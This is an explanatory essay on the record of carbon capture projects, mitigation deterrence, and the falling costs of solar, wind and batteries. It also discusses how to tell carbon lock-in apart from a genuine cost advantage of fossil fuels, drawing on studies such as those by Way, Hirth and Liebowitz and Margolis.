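The best-known large-scale capture projects fell short of their targets. In 2014 the Canadian utility SaskPower added capture to a unit of its Boundary Dam coal station for about C$1.5 billion. It expected to capture a million tonnes of CO2 a year, but equipment trouble kept it below that. By early 2023, more than eight years after capture began, it had captured about 5 million tonnes. SaskPower sells most of the CO2 to an oil company, which injects it to push out more oil, a practice called enhanced oil recovery.

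Petra Nova, a $1 billion carbon capture project at a coal-fired power station in Texas, began operating in 2017 and captured about 17% less CO2 than planned over its first three years. The technology mostly worked, but the project depended on income from enhanced oil recovery, and its owners shut it down in May 2020 after the oil price collapsed. It restarted in 2023.

Western Australia allowed Chevron to develop the Gorgon gas field on condition that it stored at least 80% of the CO2 it removed from the gas. Gas exports began in 2016, but storage did not start until August 2019. Problems with the wells that control underground pressure then limited injection. In the year to June 2024, Gorgon stored about 1.6 million tonnes, roughly 30% of the CO2 removed. In *Carbon capture does not reduce emissions*, Jacobson notes that Gorgon was still missing its targets. Chevron bought carbon offsets,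 credits for emission cuts elsewhere, to make up for its early shortfall.

Projects can fall short of their capacity even when the equipment works. Sleipner averaged 0.8 million tonnes a year over its first 20 years, below its capacity of a million, because the field produced less gas and so less CO2. Clean Air Task Force also points out that companies built several projects to gain experience, and that few had to store as much CO2 as they could. This helps explain the shortfalls, though Gorgon did have such a requirement.

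### How often projects fail

Most planned carbon capture projects never operate. Abdulla (2021) estimates that over 80% of proposed projects fail. Wang, Akimoto and Nemet (2021) found that most of 263 projects from 1995 to 2018 had failed, and that each additional million tonnes of annual capacity raised the risk of failure by nearly 50%. This is discouraging because carbon capture needs large plants to affect the climate.

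Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024), in *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, found that 88% of the capture capacity planned between 1972 and 2018 never operated. In electricity, the figure was over 90%. They estimated that capacity would reach 0.07 billion tonnes of CO2 a year by 2030 if the old failure rate continued. It would reach 0.37 billion if plans doubled by 2025 and the failure rate fell to 45%, the rate for American nuclear plans in the 1970s. The median pathway for limiting warming to 1.5°C had 0.9 billion tonnes a year by 2030.

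Only 10% of the pathways that Kazlou and colleagues examined had CCS growing at a rate they considered feasible through the century, and nearly all of those stored less than 600 billion tonnes of CO2 by 2100. This limit depends on which technologies CCS is compared with. If no project failed and CCS grew as fast as the scrubbers that remove sulphur from power station exhaust, the total could reach about 1,100 billion tonnes. Kazlou and colleagues consider that highly unrealistic, because scrubbers don't need pipelines or storage sites.

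In the Carbon Brief explainer *Q&A*, Gabbatiss (2026) counts 75 carbon capture projects operating in February 2026, able to capture 62.5 million tonnes of CO2 a year, less than 0.2% of the CO2 from fossil fuels. About 49 million tonnes came from processing fossil fuels, and about 45 million went to enhanced oil recovery. Another 94 million tonnes of capacity was under construction, and 1,280 million was planned. If 88% of the planned capacity fails, about 150 million tonnes will remain.

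Carbon capture projects still appear to fail often. Only 29% of those due to start in 2024 were operating by September 2025 (Anchondo, 2025, *Carbon capture projects often miss deadlines*). In Europe, companies cancelled 5.4 million tonnes of annual capture capacity in 2025 and approved 4.2 million, according to IEEFA, a think tank critical of CCS.

### Mitigation deterrence

A failed project wastes money, but it may do more harm if people relied on it. Mitigation deterrence occurs when the prospect of capturing or removing carbon later reduces or delays emission cuts. Removal methods include machines that take CO2 from the air and power stations that burn crops and store the CO2 the crops absorbed.

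In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson (2020) argue that each new technological promise made it easier to put off cutting emissions. They trace five phases of climate policy, each with its own kind of target and favoured technologies. Around the 1992 Rio summit, governments spoke of stabilising the climate through efficiency, nuclear power and forests. The 1997 Kyoto agreement set percentage cuts in emissions, and CCS joined the list of technologies. By the 2009 Copenhagen summit, the target was a concentration of CO2 in the air, and modellers had combined CCS with burning crops. Carbon budgets came next, along with a wider range of removal methods, followed by the temperature limits of the 2015 Paris agreement.

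The sequence fits their argument, but it cannot show that governments would have acted sooner without the promises. Better science also changed the targets. Carbon budgets, for instance, became prominent after researchers showed that warming depends mainly on the total CO2 emitted.

McLaren (2020) estimated the possible damage in *Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques*. He considers three routes:

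- Governments count on removals in place of emission cuts, and the removals never arrive. He assumes that this could happen to about 70% of the removals models expect, adding 180–840 billion tonnes of CO2.
- Removal has side effects that raise emissions, which he calls rebounds. They could add 90–490 billion tonnes.
- Governments and companies forgo cuts because they vaguely expect removals that are in nobody's plans. He assumes this affects 17–27% of the cuts needed, adding 670–1,090 billion tonnes.

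Enhanced oil recovery is an example of a rebound. Suppose an oil company injects half a tonne of CO2 to produce an extra barrel of oil, and burning that barrel releases 0.43 tonnes. If the barrel replaces one from another oilfield, injection saves half a tonne, minus the emissions from the energy used. If the barrel adds to the oil people burn, its emissions cancel almost all of that saving.

At the upper end, the three routes add about 2,400 billion tonnes, which McLaren estimates could cause up to 1.4°C of extra warming. The IPCC's central estimate of warming per tonne would give about 1.1°C. The third route makes up most of the lower total and nearly half of the upper one, and it depends on an assumption about how people respond to a promise. The upper total also assumes that governments don't cut emissions faster when they see removals falling short. McLaren calls the estimate preliminary,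 and it is more useful for showing the possible scale of the risk than as a forecast.

### Do people give up on emission cuts?

In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*, Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) tested whether learning about carbon removal changed support for emission cuts among 984 American adults. Those who read about capturing CO2 from the air, or from burning crops, saw climate change as less of a threat, which indirectly lowered their support for cuts. Reading about planting forests did not have this effect.

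*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz, 2016) reports a German experiment that found no such weakening. Participants who were told about a proposal to cool the planet by putting particles in the upper atmosphere spent more of their own money on carbon offsets than the others did, perhaps because the idea alarmed them. Carbon capture is less frightening, so the result may not apply to it.

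Neither experiment tests McLaren's argument very well, because it is mainly about governments, companies and the modellers who advise them. A minister can use a promise of future carbon capture to justify approving a gas-fired power station even if no voter has heard of the technology.

Oil companies' behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Gabbatiss quotes Lund University researcher Lina Lefstad, who says that if CCS were as profitable for the industry as critics fear, it would already exist on a large scale. A 2021 study found that fossil fuel companies had invested relatively little in it. This counts against the idea that CCS itself makes them rich. But the promise of CCS can delay regulation even if no one builds a plant, so low investment doesn't rule out deterrence.

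### Where capture has few alternatives

The case for carbon capture is strongest in cement production, which causes about 7% of global CO2 emissions. Much of this CO2 comes from the limestone as it turns into lime, so running the kiln on clean electricity would not prevent it. In 2025, Heidelberg Materials opened a plant designed to capture about half the emissions from its cement works in Brevik, Norway. Parts of the chemical industry also have few alternatives to capture.

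Most pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C use some CCS, and those that use little or none rely on large changes elsewhere, such as much lower energy demand. Rejecting CCS altogether would therefore make the other cuts harder, but that doesn't justify using it everywhere. According to Gabbatiss, a 2023 University of Oxford working paper found that a pathway with little CCS would cost about $1 trillion a year less than one with a lot, though cement and chemicals would probably still need it. Since 2021 the IEA has cut the amount of power-station CCS in its net-zero scenario by at least a third, as renewables have become cheaper.

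Developers have not followed these priorities. Heavy industry accounts for 60% of the CO2 captured in that scenario in 2050 but less than 10% of announced capture capacity.

A useful carbon capture project cuts emissions that no cheaper method could cut, and it captures CO2 from the day it opens. It stores the CO2 permanently without using it to produce more oil, and its owner loses money by venting it. At Snøhvit, Norway made storage a condition of the development, taxed emissions and required a permit for venting. Gorgon also had a storage condition, but gas exports began three years before storage did, and Chevron could make up for missed targets with offsets. A project is more likely to delay emission cuts if it wins approval for a new fossil fuel plant by promising to capture CO2 later. Governments can also set separate targets for emission cuts and removals, so that a promised removal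 can't excuse a missed cut.

### Net Power's gas plant

Net Power, an American company, set out to build gas power stations with almost no emissions by burning gas in pure oxygen instead of air. The exhaust was CO2 and water, which were easy to separate. In 2025 the company turned to conventional capture, which catches about 90% of the CO2. In August 2026 it decided to build the first phase of its West Texas project without carbon capture, and it wrote off $193.7 million for its original technology and demonstration plant, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Net Power Pivot 2.0* (2026).

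Heatmap News' *Net Power Surrendered Its Clean Dreams to Data Center Demand* (2026) reports that Net Power has bought 10 gas engines for a site where it plans to supply a data centre. Developers now plan 189 gigawatts of gas power at American data centres, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026). Net Power's chief executive, Danny Rice, said clean power was important but would reach scale only once supply was reliable and affordable. Heatmap News also blames weak public support. A federal tax credit pays up to $85 for each tonne of CO2 stored, and Congress made it more generous in 2025, but this has not been enough to spread carbon capture and storage in the power sector.

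Demand from data centres can't be the whole explanation, because the company had already given up its own design a year earlier. Other buyers will still pay for capture. In 2025, Google agreed to buy electricity from a planned 400-megawatt gas plant with CCS in Illinois, according to POWER Magazine's *POWERnews* (2025).

Net Power's case shows how a low-carbon project can become an ordinary gas plant while keeping open the possibility of adding capture later. It doesn't prove mitigation deterrence, because there is no evidence that the company's promise stopped anyone from building something cleaner. In a press release that August, Net Power described its equipment as "designed to accommodate carbon capture in later phases". By November it was also negotiating to supply an unnamed AI developer at another Texas site, though neither side had committed, according to MarketBeat's *NET Power Q3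 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). Now that the federal limits on power station emissions have been repealed, capture in the later phases will depend mainly on whether a customer or the tax credit covers the cost.

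## Falling costs of solar, wind and batteries

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) notes that carbon capture has not become any cheaper in the 50 years that oil companies have been buying captured CO2. Over roughly the same period, solar power went from a niche technology used on satellites to one of the cheapest ways to generate electricity, and it now costs less than a thousandth of what it did in 1958.

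### Wright's law

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time total output doubled. Wright's law applies the same pattern to the cost of any technology:

unit cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^−w

learning rate = 1 − 2^−w

A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a w of about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the cost is $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $11 after ten, since 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107. Ten doublings multiply cumulative output by about a thousand. This is much easier for a new technology than for an old one, because a firm that has made a thousand panels needs to reach a total of only a million, while an industry that has made a billion would need to reach a trillion.

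*Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), estimates learning rates of 34% for solar and 25% for onshore wind, based on the full cost of building a plant. The rates vary widely by region. For solar, the rate is 49% in Europe and 22% in China. The higher European rate probably reflects the growth of Chinese factories, which made the panels Europeans bought cheaper, rather than faster learning in Europe. European costs therefore fell a long way while European capacity doubled only a few times.

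The learning rate also depends on the period and on which costs are included. For wind turbines alone, the data in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) imply a rate of only about 5%.

### What new plants cost

Dardour and colleagues give these global averages for 2025:

| Technology | Cost in 2025 | Change since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | $44 per megawatt-hour | −89% |
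| Onshore wind | $33 per megawatt-hour | −71% |
| Offshore wind | $78 per megawatt-hour | −63% |
| Four-hour grid battery, installed | $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage | about −95% |

The cost of batteries fell by close to 30% in 2025 alone. China built most of the new wind and solar capacity, which lowers the average costs. Excluding China, solar costs $55 and onshore wind $51.

More than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil fuel plant in the same market. In 2024, new solar was on average 41% cheaper than the cheapest fossil alternative, and onshore wind was 53% cheaper, according to IRENA's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025). IRENA exists to promote renewables, but the research firm BloombergNEF, which Dardour and colleagues cite, also finds wind or solar cheapest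 in the main markets. It estimates that electricity from new gas plants costs a record average of about $102 per megawatt-hour. A shortage of gas turbines, partly due to demand from data centres, has roughly doubled the cost of building a gas plant.

The comparison is closer where gas is cheap. In the United States, electricity from a new gas plant costs about $53 per megawatt-hour, compared with $40 for onshore wind and an average of $62 for new solar. These figures leave out most of the cost of supplying power when there is no sun or wind.

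### Why fossil fuels and nuclear power did not get cheaper

After adjusting for inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about as much now as they did 140 years ago. Way and colleagues explain that companies keep getting better at finding and extracting fuel, but they also use up the easiest deposits, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Coal-fired electricity became cheaper for part of the 20th century because power stations improved. As the stations improved, fuel made up more of the remaining cost, and further improvements saved less.

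Greater output doesn't automatically make a technology cheaper. For most technologies, costs have stayed roughly flat after inflation. The costs of nuclear power have often risen, even though it uses little fuel. Solar panels and batteries may have done better because they are small and identical, so a factory can test a change on thousands of units, while the builder of a nuclear station waits years to try one on the next station. But Way and colleagues note that this modularity explains only a small part of the differences between technologies.

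### How solar became cheap

The first customers for solar panels had few other ways to get electricity. Satellites used them from 1958, followed by navigation buoys, remote telephone equipment and pocket calculators. In *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019), Gregory Nemet describes how the lead then passed from one country to another. American laboratories did much of the early research. Japan began subsidising rooftop systems on a large scale in 1994, and a German law of 2000 guaranteed solar owners a high price for their electricity for 20 years. Chinese companies built factories to meet German demand, often with equipment bought from Western suppliers.

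*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik, 2018) calculates how much each change in solar panels contributed to the fall in their cost between 1980 and 2012. More efficient panels accounted for almost a quarter of the fall. Public and private research was the most important underlying cause, but after 2001 larger factories mattered nearly as much. Subsidies helped with both by expanding the market, which gave companies a reason to pay for research and build larger factories.

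China's share of the credit for cheaper solar power depends on how the fall in cost is measured. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put it at only 0.05% of the total fall since 1957. They reason that if solar electricity cost $10,000 a unit in 1957, it cost $10 by 2005, before Chinese panels reached the world market, and costs $1 now. They credit China with about half of the last step, or $5 out of nearly $10,000. But this measure gives almost no weight to that step, which made solar cheaper than coal. If each tenfold fall counts equally, there have been four, and half of the last one is about an eighth of the total.

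Some of the recent fall in solar panel prices also came from lower profits for manufacturers. Prices dropped by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, when Chinese companies had built too many factories and were selling panels at close to the cost of production.

### Did escape need a push from outside?

In a sequel to his first paper on lock-in, Unruh (2002) argued that a fossil fuel system was unlikely to escape lock-in on its own and would probably need outside forces. Carley's *Historical analysis of U.S. electricity markets* reports that Unruh thought the most likely such force was a "triggering" event that would push policymakers to act.

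Solar's history partly supports Unruh's claim that change comes from outside the system. The oil crises of the 1970s led several governments, including Japan's, to fund solar research. But the German law of 2000 came from inside, since Unruh's techno-institutional complex includes the government. For an Indian or American utility, cheap panels came from outside, because Germans had paid for much of the early demand and the Chinese had built the factories. The claim therefore holds fairly well for a single country that imports its panels, but less well for the world as a whole, where governments that were themselves part of fossil fuel systems paid for the alternative.

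Carley traced American electricity from the 1880s and concluded that escaping carbon lock-in may not require a triggering event, because the companies, governments and customers that had built the old system were already changing it. She cautioned that a historical study cannot prove causes and that the escape was incomplete. Pearson (2016) also thinks that lock-in can be overcome, but that this usually takes deliberate action by companies or governments. WRI's *Breaking Carbon Lock-In through Innovation and Decline* cites research on innovations that grow in niche markets until an opportunity opens. Solar grew this way in satellites and calculators.

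Unruh also distinguished policies by how much of the system they change. A government can treat only the emissions, replace some components, or replace the whole design, and he thought some of these options would become available only after lock-in had ended. A large solar farm replaces a component. It uses the same wires and serves the same appliances as a coal station, and a utility can own it, so it could spread without anyone first dismantling the system.

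### The forecasts of Way and colleagues

Way and colleagues asked what it would cost to replace fossil fuels if clean technologies kept to their historical learning rates. They turned Wright's law into a forecast with a margin of error:

yearly change in log cost = −w × yearly change in log cumulative output + random shock + 0.19 × last year's shock

Past data for each technology determine w and the size of the shocks. Running the formula many times gives a range of possible costs. The forecasts for coal, oil and gas use a different model, in which prices fluctuate but tend to return to their long-run average.

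Researchers tested the method by making forecasts from past dates, using only the data available then, and comparing them with actual costs up to 20 years later. They made about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, and the errors were about as large as the method had predicted. When Way and colleagues repeated the test for solar, wind and batteries, most of the later costs fell within the 95% range. The forecasts were less accurate for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water and have a short record. All these tests used the true figures for later output, so they show only that the formula can predict costs when output is known, and did not test forecasts of output itself.

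The models that inform international climate policy did much worse. Their 2,905 projections for the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020 showed an average fall of 2.6% a year, and none showed a fall as fast as 6%. The cost fell by 15% a year, a total fall of 80% over the decade, compared with 23% at the average projected rate. Many of the models set a minimum cost for solar, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it.

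Way and colleagues then compared three futures that supply the same energy services. Fossil fuels disappear by about 2050 in the fast transition, disappear by about 2070 in the slow one, and remain dominant in the third future. The fast transition has about an 80% chance of costing less than staying with fossil fuels, before counting any benefit to the climate. Its expected saving up to 2070 is about $12 trillion if future costs are discounted at 1.4% a year, and about $5 trillion at 5%. The slow transition saves less because the world buys fossil fuels for longer. At the 1.4% rate, a transition based mainly on nuclear power would cost about $25 trillion more than staying with fossil fuels.

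The 80% holds only if the world builds clean technology as fast as the scenario assumes, which Way and colleagues say will probably need government support. The fossil fuel prices in their model also don't respond to demand. If demand collapsed, the cheapest producers could sell for less, and keeping some fossil fuels would look better than it does in the model. A saving for the world over 50 years also doesn't give the owner of a paid-off coal station a reason to close it.

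### Does output lower the cost, or does time?

If cumulative output grows by 30% a year and the learning rate is 20%, Wright's law predicts that the cost will fall by about 8% a year. A general form of Moore's law, which originally described computer chips, gives the same prediction if it assumes that the cost falls by 8% every year, regardless of output. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) applied this form of Moore's law to 53 technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* compared the two rules and found that their errors were highly correlated, so forecasting accuracy gives little reason to prefer either.

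Wright's law can also produce absurd results. In the same data, milk became about 2% cheaper each year over 78 years, while cumulative output grew by only 0.7% a year. Under Wright's law, this would mean that each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost of milk by 83%. It is much more likely that milk became cheaper for reasons that had little to do with how much farmers had already produced.

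Demand probably caused a good part of the fall in solar costs. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of the Second World War indicating that extra demand lowered prices, although a plain time trend predicted them about as well. Kavlak and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they identify what changed in the panels and factories. Still, a learning rate measured from past data may exaggerate how much another subsidy would lower costs. If time alone lowered costs, the German subsidies would have bought panels early without making later ones cheaper, and a country could simply wait. Way and colleagues also ran their scenarios with Moore's law, which assumes that costs fall with time regardless of demand, and the fast transition still came out cheaper.

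### How long costs can keep falling

Baumgärtner and Farmer separated the cost of the panel or turbine from the cost of everything else a project needs before it starts generating, such as foundations, wiring, labour and permits. For solar, both costs have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of wind projects have not fallen, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar falls to about $8 by 2050, or $12–15 if its growth slows.

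Farmer also co-wrote the 2022 paper, which reported no evidence for cost floors. The new floor comes from component data rather than a modeller's assumption, but its exact value is doubtful. IRENA's average cost for onshore wind is already $33 per megawatt-hour, largely because of cheap Chinese projects.

The cost of building solar farms fell more slowly in 2025 than its trend predicts. The world's solar capacity grew by 27% that year, which at IRENA's learning rate of 34% should have cut the cost by about 13%, but it fell by about 6%. One year is weak evidence, and IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) reported a fall of more than 10% for 2024. But the cost of solar electricity hardly changed in either year, mainly because borrowing became more expensive and new plants ran slightly less. Dardour and colleagues expect the cost of building solar to drop from $667 per kilowatt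 in 2025 to $351 in 2035. If it fell by 12% a year, it would reach about $186 by 2035.

### The cost of borrowing

The owner of a solar farm pays for nearly all of it before selling any electricity, so the cost of that electricity depends heavily on the return that lenders and investors require. Dardour and colleagues put this cost of capital, after inflation, at about 3% in countries such as the United States and above 10% in the riskiest economies. A solar farm built at the 2025 average cost of $667 per kilowatt, and run at 16% of its capacity for 25 years, produces electricity for about $27 per megawatt-hour if capital costs 3% and about $52 if it costs 10%, excluding upkeep. Expensive capital raises the cost of gas power less, because much of that cost is fuel, which the owner buys as the plant runs.

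Many poor countries have more sun than Germany but lose some of that advantage because financing costs more there. Baumgärtner and Farmer attribute about a quarter of the variation in solar costs between countries, and about 40% of the variation in wind costs, to the cost of capital. Long-term contracts can help with this problem, but more factories will not solve it. Dardour and colleagues cite research which found that guaranteed revenue can cut the cost of renewable electricity by 30–40% by making projects cheaper to finance.

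### Dependence on Chinese factories

China has more than 90% of the world's capacity to manufacture solar equipment, compared with about 2% in the United States and 1% in the European Union. The increasing returns that helped solar compete with coal now give Chinese manufacturers an advantage over those in other countries. A new factory elsewhere starts with higher costs and struggles to win the orders it would need to catch up. Protecting domestic manufacturers is expensive. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, Chinese panels cost about a sixth as much as panels in protected markets such as Japan.

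This dependence differs from relying on imported fuel. A gas plant can't run without gas, but installed solar panels would keep working for decades if China stopped exporting them. The importer would lose access to new panels and some spare parts, which would slow its transition but not cause an immediate blackout. Chinese policy would still affect the prices it pays. In April 2026 China ended a tax rebate on exports of some solar products, and it is trying to reduce the number of manufacturers. Dardour and colleagues expect these changes, along with more expensive raw materials, to raise the cost of new projects in 2026.

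Batteries show that an early lead for one design does not always last. Lithium iron phosphate cells displaced nickel-based ones within a few years and accounted for about 94% of new grid storage in 2025. Sodium-ion cells, which need no lithium, are starting to sell. A new chemistry could give other countries a chance to enter the market, but Chinese companies can switch to it too.

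## Telling lock-in apart from a real cost advantage

Low prices are enough to explain why cheap solar panels sell well, and they may also explain the long dominance of coal, oil and gas. If nothing else could do the same jobs for the same money, customers were choosing sensibly and there was no lock-in.

### The case for plain cost

A kilogram of petrol holds about 12 kilowatt-hours of energy, while a kilogram of electric-car battery holds less than 0.2. A petrol engine wastes most of its fuel as heat, but the petrol for a given journey still weighs roughly a twentieth as much as the battery. Coal can sit in a heap for months, and a gas-fired power station can start when people want electricity, but wind and sunshine cannot be stockpiled or turned on when needed.

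Fossil fuels have also not run out. *Will We Ever Stop Using Fossil Fuels?* (Covert, Greenstone and Knittel, 2016) found that for over 30 years the world's proven reserves of oil and gas stayed at about 50 years' worth of consumption, because companies kept finding more. In the United States, the share of exploratory wells that struck oil or gas rose from 16% in the late 1960s to 69% in 2007, then fell to about 50%. Better technology also turned previously useless deposits into reserves. When Canada began to count its growing tar sands projects in 1999, the world's oil reserves rose by about 10%.

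Covert and colleagues warned against comparing future electric cars with current petrol cars, since petrol engines improve by about 2% a year. They calculated that with batteries at $325 per kilowatt-hour, oil would have to cost more than $420 a barrel in 2020 for an electric car to be cheaper for an American driver. With batteries at $125 per kilowatt-hour, the US government's target, the break-even oil price was $115 a barrel.

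Some of this is out of date. They cited official forecasts that average American solar power would stay about $50 per megawatt-hour more expensive than gas, but the gap is now about $9, and onshore wind is cheaper than both. The research firm BloombergNEF put the average battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025. At that price, and with oil at $114 a barrel, the electric car is cheaper than the petrol car by their own calculation. It would still be more expensive with oil in the $60s, as it was before the war in Iran, so the argument still has some force in countries that tax petrol lightly.

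Even if the cost explanation is right, governments can still have reason to act on fossil fuels. Covert and colleagues wanted a carbon price and more public research, because the market price leaves out climate damage. At $43 per tonne of CO2, that damage adds about $20 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from gas and $40 to one from coal. A carbon price would be most of the remedy if unpriced damage were the whole problem, but if fossil fuels are also locked in, it will achieve less than we would expect from costs alone.

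### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), accepted that the past constrains the present but denied that this usually matters. They distinguished three degrees of path dependence:

- In the first degree, an old choice still shapes what people do, but nobody is worse off for it. A firm that keeps an old machine because running it costs less than buying a new one is an example, and so is the owner of a coal station that is already paid for.
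- In the second degree, the choice turns out to be a mistake, but nobody could have known at the time.
- In the third degree, people knew of a better alternative that they could feasibly have chosen, and they passed it over.

Only the third is an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis thought it lacked convincing examples. The most famous candidate was the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists were stuck with it even though August Dvorak's layout was much faster. He said a typist would recover the cost of retraining within ten days.

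The evidence for the Dvorak keyboard was poor. A US Navy test reported that production rose by about 74% after retraining, but the keyboard's designer was the Navy's efficiency expert (Library of Congress, 2023). A fairer government study in 1956 retrained one group of typists on Dvorak for 100 hours, until they regained their old speed, then gave them further practice while a matched group practised on QWERTY. *Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that the Dvorak keyboard showed no benefit, and the government kept its typewriters. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The ergonomic studies they cited put Dvorak only about 2–6% ahead.

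They also had a theoretical reason to expect few such errors. Someone who owns the better technology can sell it at a loss to early buyers and recover the money later. In their example, two towns compete for 100 firms, and each firm that joins a town makes it more attractive to the next. The landowner in the town with more long-run potential can afford to spend 2,090 units to attract firms, while the rival can afford only 1,450. Sony's Betamax video recorder had a two-year lead in the American market, but VHS overtook it within months because VHS tapes ran longer and the owners of VHS recruited partners to sell it.

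This reasoning works badly for the climate, because nobody can own the benefit of a cooler planet. A company that sells clean power below cost to win the market can recover its losses through later profits on electricity, but it can't collect the value of the flood damage it prevents. The test also risks ruling out lock-in by definition. Lock-in is a theory about why coordination fails, but Liebowitz and Margolis count the cost of organising a switch as a cost like any other. If a switch never happens because organising it is too expensive, they conclude that it wasn't worth making.

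### The test in 1900, 1980 and today

In 1900 coal had no rival for most purposes. Hydropower needed a suitable river, and practical solar panels were half a century away. It is harder to judge whether lock-in kept out the electric car. Liebowitz and Margolis objected that this claim can't be refuted, because nobody can know how good batteries would have become with a century of investment. Choosing coal was at worst a second-degree error, meaning a reasonable choice at the time that proved inferior in hindsight, once climate damage was counted. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated in 1896 that CO2 would warm the planet, but he expected the change to be slow and mostly welcome.

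By 1980, whether fossil fuels persisted because of lock-in or a real cost advantage depended on the alternative. Solar power was far too expensive for the grid, but the British government had just identified large cost-effective energy savings, and France was building nuclear stations. Unless the energy savings had a hidden cost, passing them up was a third-degree error even without counting climate damage. Counting climate damage, building much of the new coal power was also a third-degree error. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences had estimated in 1979 that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the world by 1.5–4.5°C. The remedy may not have been feasible, however, because no country could capture most of the benefit by acting alone and no treaty yet existed.

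In most markets, new wind and solar farms now produce electricity more cheaply than new fossil fuel plants, even without counting climate damage. Building a coal plant anyway therefore seems to reflect lock-in rather than a cost advantage, provided that a wind or solar farm could do the same job. A comparison of levelised costs can't establish whether the two plants are interchangeable in this way.

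### Why levelised cost misleads

Levelised cost treats every megawatt-hour as the same product, but electricity sells for different prices at noon and on a winter evening. Suppose a solar farm produces power for $40 per megawatt-hour and sells it in sunny hours, when the price averages $30. A gas plant produces power for $80 but runs only when the price averages $100. The gas plant is the better investment even though its power costs twice as much to produce.

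Costs depend on place as well as time. Covert and colleagues cite a simulation of an American grid with 10% solar power, in which coping with passing clouds added as much as $39 per megawatt-hour when all the panels were in one location and as little as $3 when they were spread across 25 locations.

Hirth (2013), in *The Market Value of Variable Renewables*, measured the effect of timing with a ratio:

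value factor = average price a technology earns ÷ average price over all hours

In 2006, German solar power earned 1.33 times the average electricity price because the sun shines when people are working. By 2012, when solar supplied 4.5% of the country's electricity, the ratio had dropped to 1.05. Solar panels all produce at once, so on a sunny day they push the most expensive power stations out of the market and lower the price for everyone selling in that hour. Hirth reviewed earlier studies and modelled north-western Europe, and expected wind to be worth 50–80% of the average price once it reached 30% of consumption. Solar would fall about as far at only 15%, because its output is concentrated in fewer hours.

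Solar therefore has increasing returns in manufacturing but diminishing returns in the electricity market. The market effect is weaker where dams can store water for windless days. In Hirth's data, each extra percentage point of wind's share lowered wind's value factor by about 1.6 points in countries that relied on fuel-burning and nuclear stations, and by about a quarter of a point in countries with plenty of hydropower. He had only 30 observations, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

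Solar's share of Germany's electricity rose from 14% in 2024 to about 18% in 2025, according to *Solar power covers 18 percent of Germany’s electricity consumption* (2026). Modo Energy's *Solar Cannibalisation* (2025) reports that solar's value factor there fell from 98% to 54% in under three years, near the bottom of Hirth's range. The value factor is lowest in spring, and S&P Global's *Price cannibalization hits German solar in Q2* (2025) puts it at 33% for April to June 2025. pv magazine's *Solar growth drives cross-border cannibalization in Europe, says Enervis* (2025) reports ratios of 63–66% in countries such as Austria and Romania, where German exports had helped to lower midday prices.

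### Subsidies, carbon prices and batteries

Hirth blamed the weather for this decline. Brown and Reichenberg (2020), in *Decreasing market value of variable renewables can be avoided by policy action*, blamed the subsidies. In a competitive market that has had time to adjust, every kind of plant earns just enough to cover its costs. A subsidy draws in more plants than the market would support, so for the subsidised technology:

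market value = levelised cost − subsidy

If solar costs €60 and receives a subsidy of €20, investors keep building until it earns only €40 in the market. The same would happen to a subsidised nuclear station. A carbon price instead raises electricity prices in the hours when fossil fuel plants set them. Solar farms then earn little at noon and more in the morning and evening. In Brown and Reichenberg's model, wind and solar could cover their costs from the market even when they supplied more than 80% of the electricity.

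German experience gives them some support. Modo Energy estimates that fixed-price subsidies back 90% of the country's solar projects, and an owner with a guaranteed price has little reason to avoid adding to a glut. But a carbon price only passes the cost of variable weather on to customers, and the higher the carbon price needed, the larger the advantage fossil fuels still have. In Hirth's model, a high carbon price could even lower the value of wind, because it encouraged companies to build nuclear stations, whose low running costs kept the market price down in windy hours.

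Storage reduces the problem. Hirth tested pumped hydropower and found that when solar had a 15% share, its value factor was 5 to 9 points higher with double the existing storage than with none. Wind gained less because windy and calm spells last for days, longer than the reservoirs could cover.

Batteries were too expensive to matter when he wrote. Ember, a think tank that supports clean power, now estimates that storing a megawatt-hour in a battery costs $65. According to its report *Batteries now cheap enough to deliver solar when it is needed*, moving half of a solar farm's output to the night adds about $33 per megawatt-hour to an average solar cost of $43, for a total of $76. That is well below the world average of about $102 for new gas power but above the US figure of $53.

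The $65 assumes that the battery is used regularly. Charging it once a year instead of daily, to store summer solar power for winter, would raise the cost to about $24,000 per megawatt-hour. Even in sunny cities, long cloudy spells are the main obstacle to running on solar and batteries alone, according to Carbon Brief's *How solar panels and batteries can now run close to 24/365*. Stored fuel still has a real cost advantage in a northern winter.

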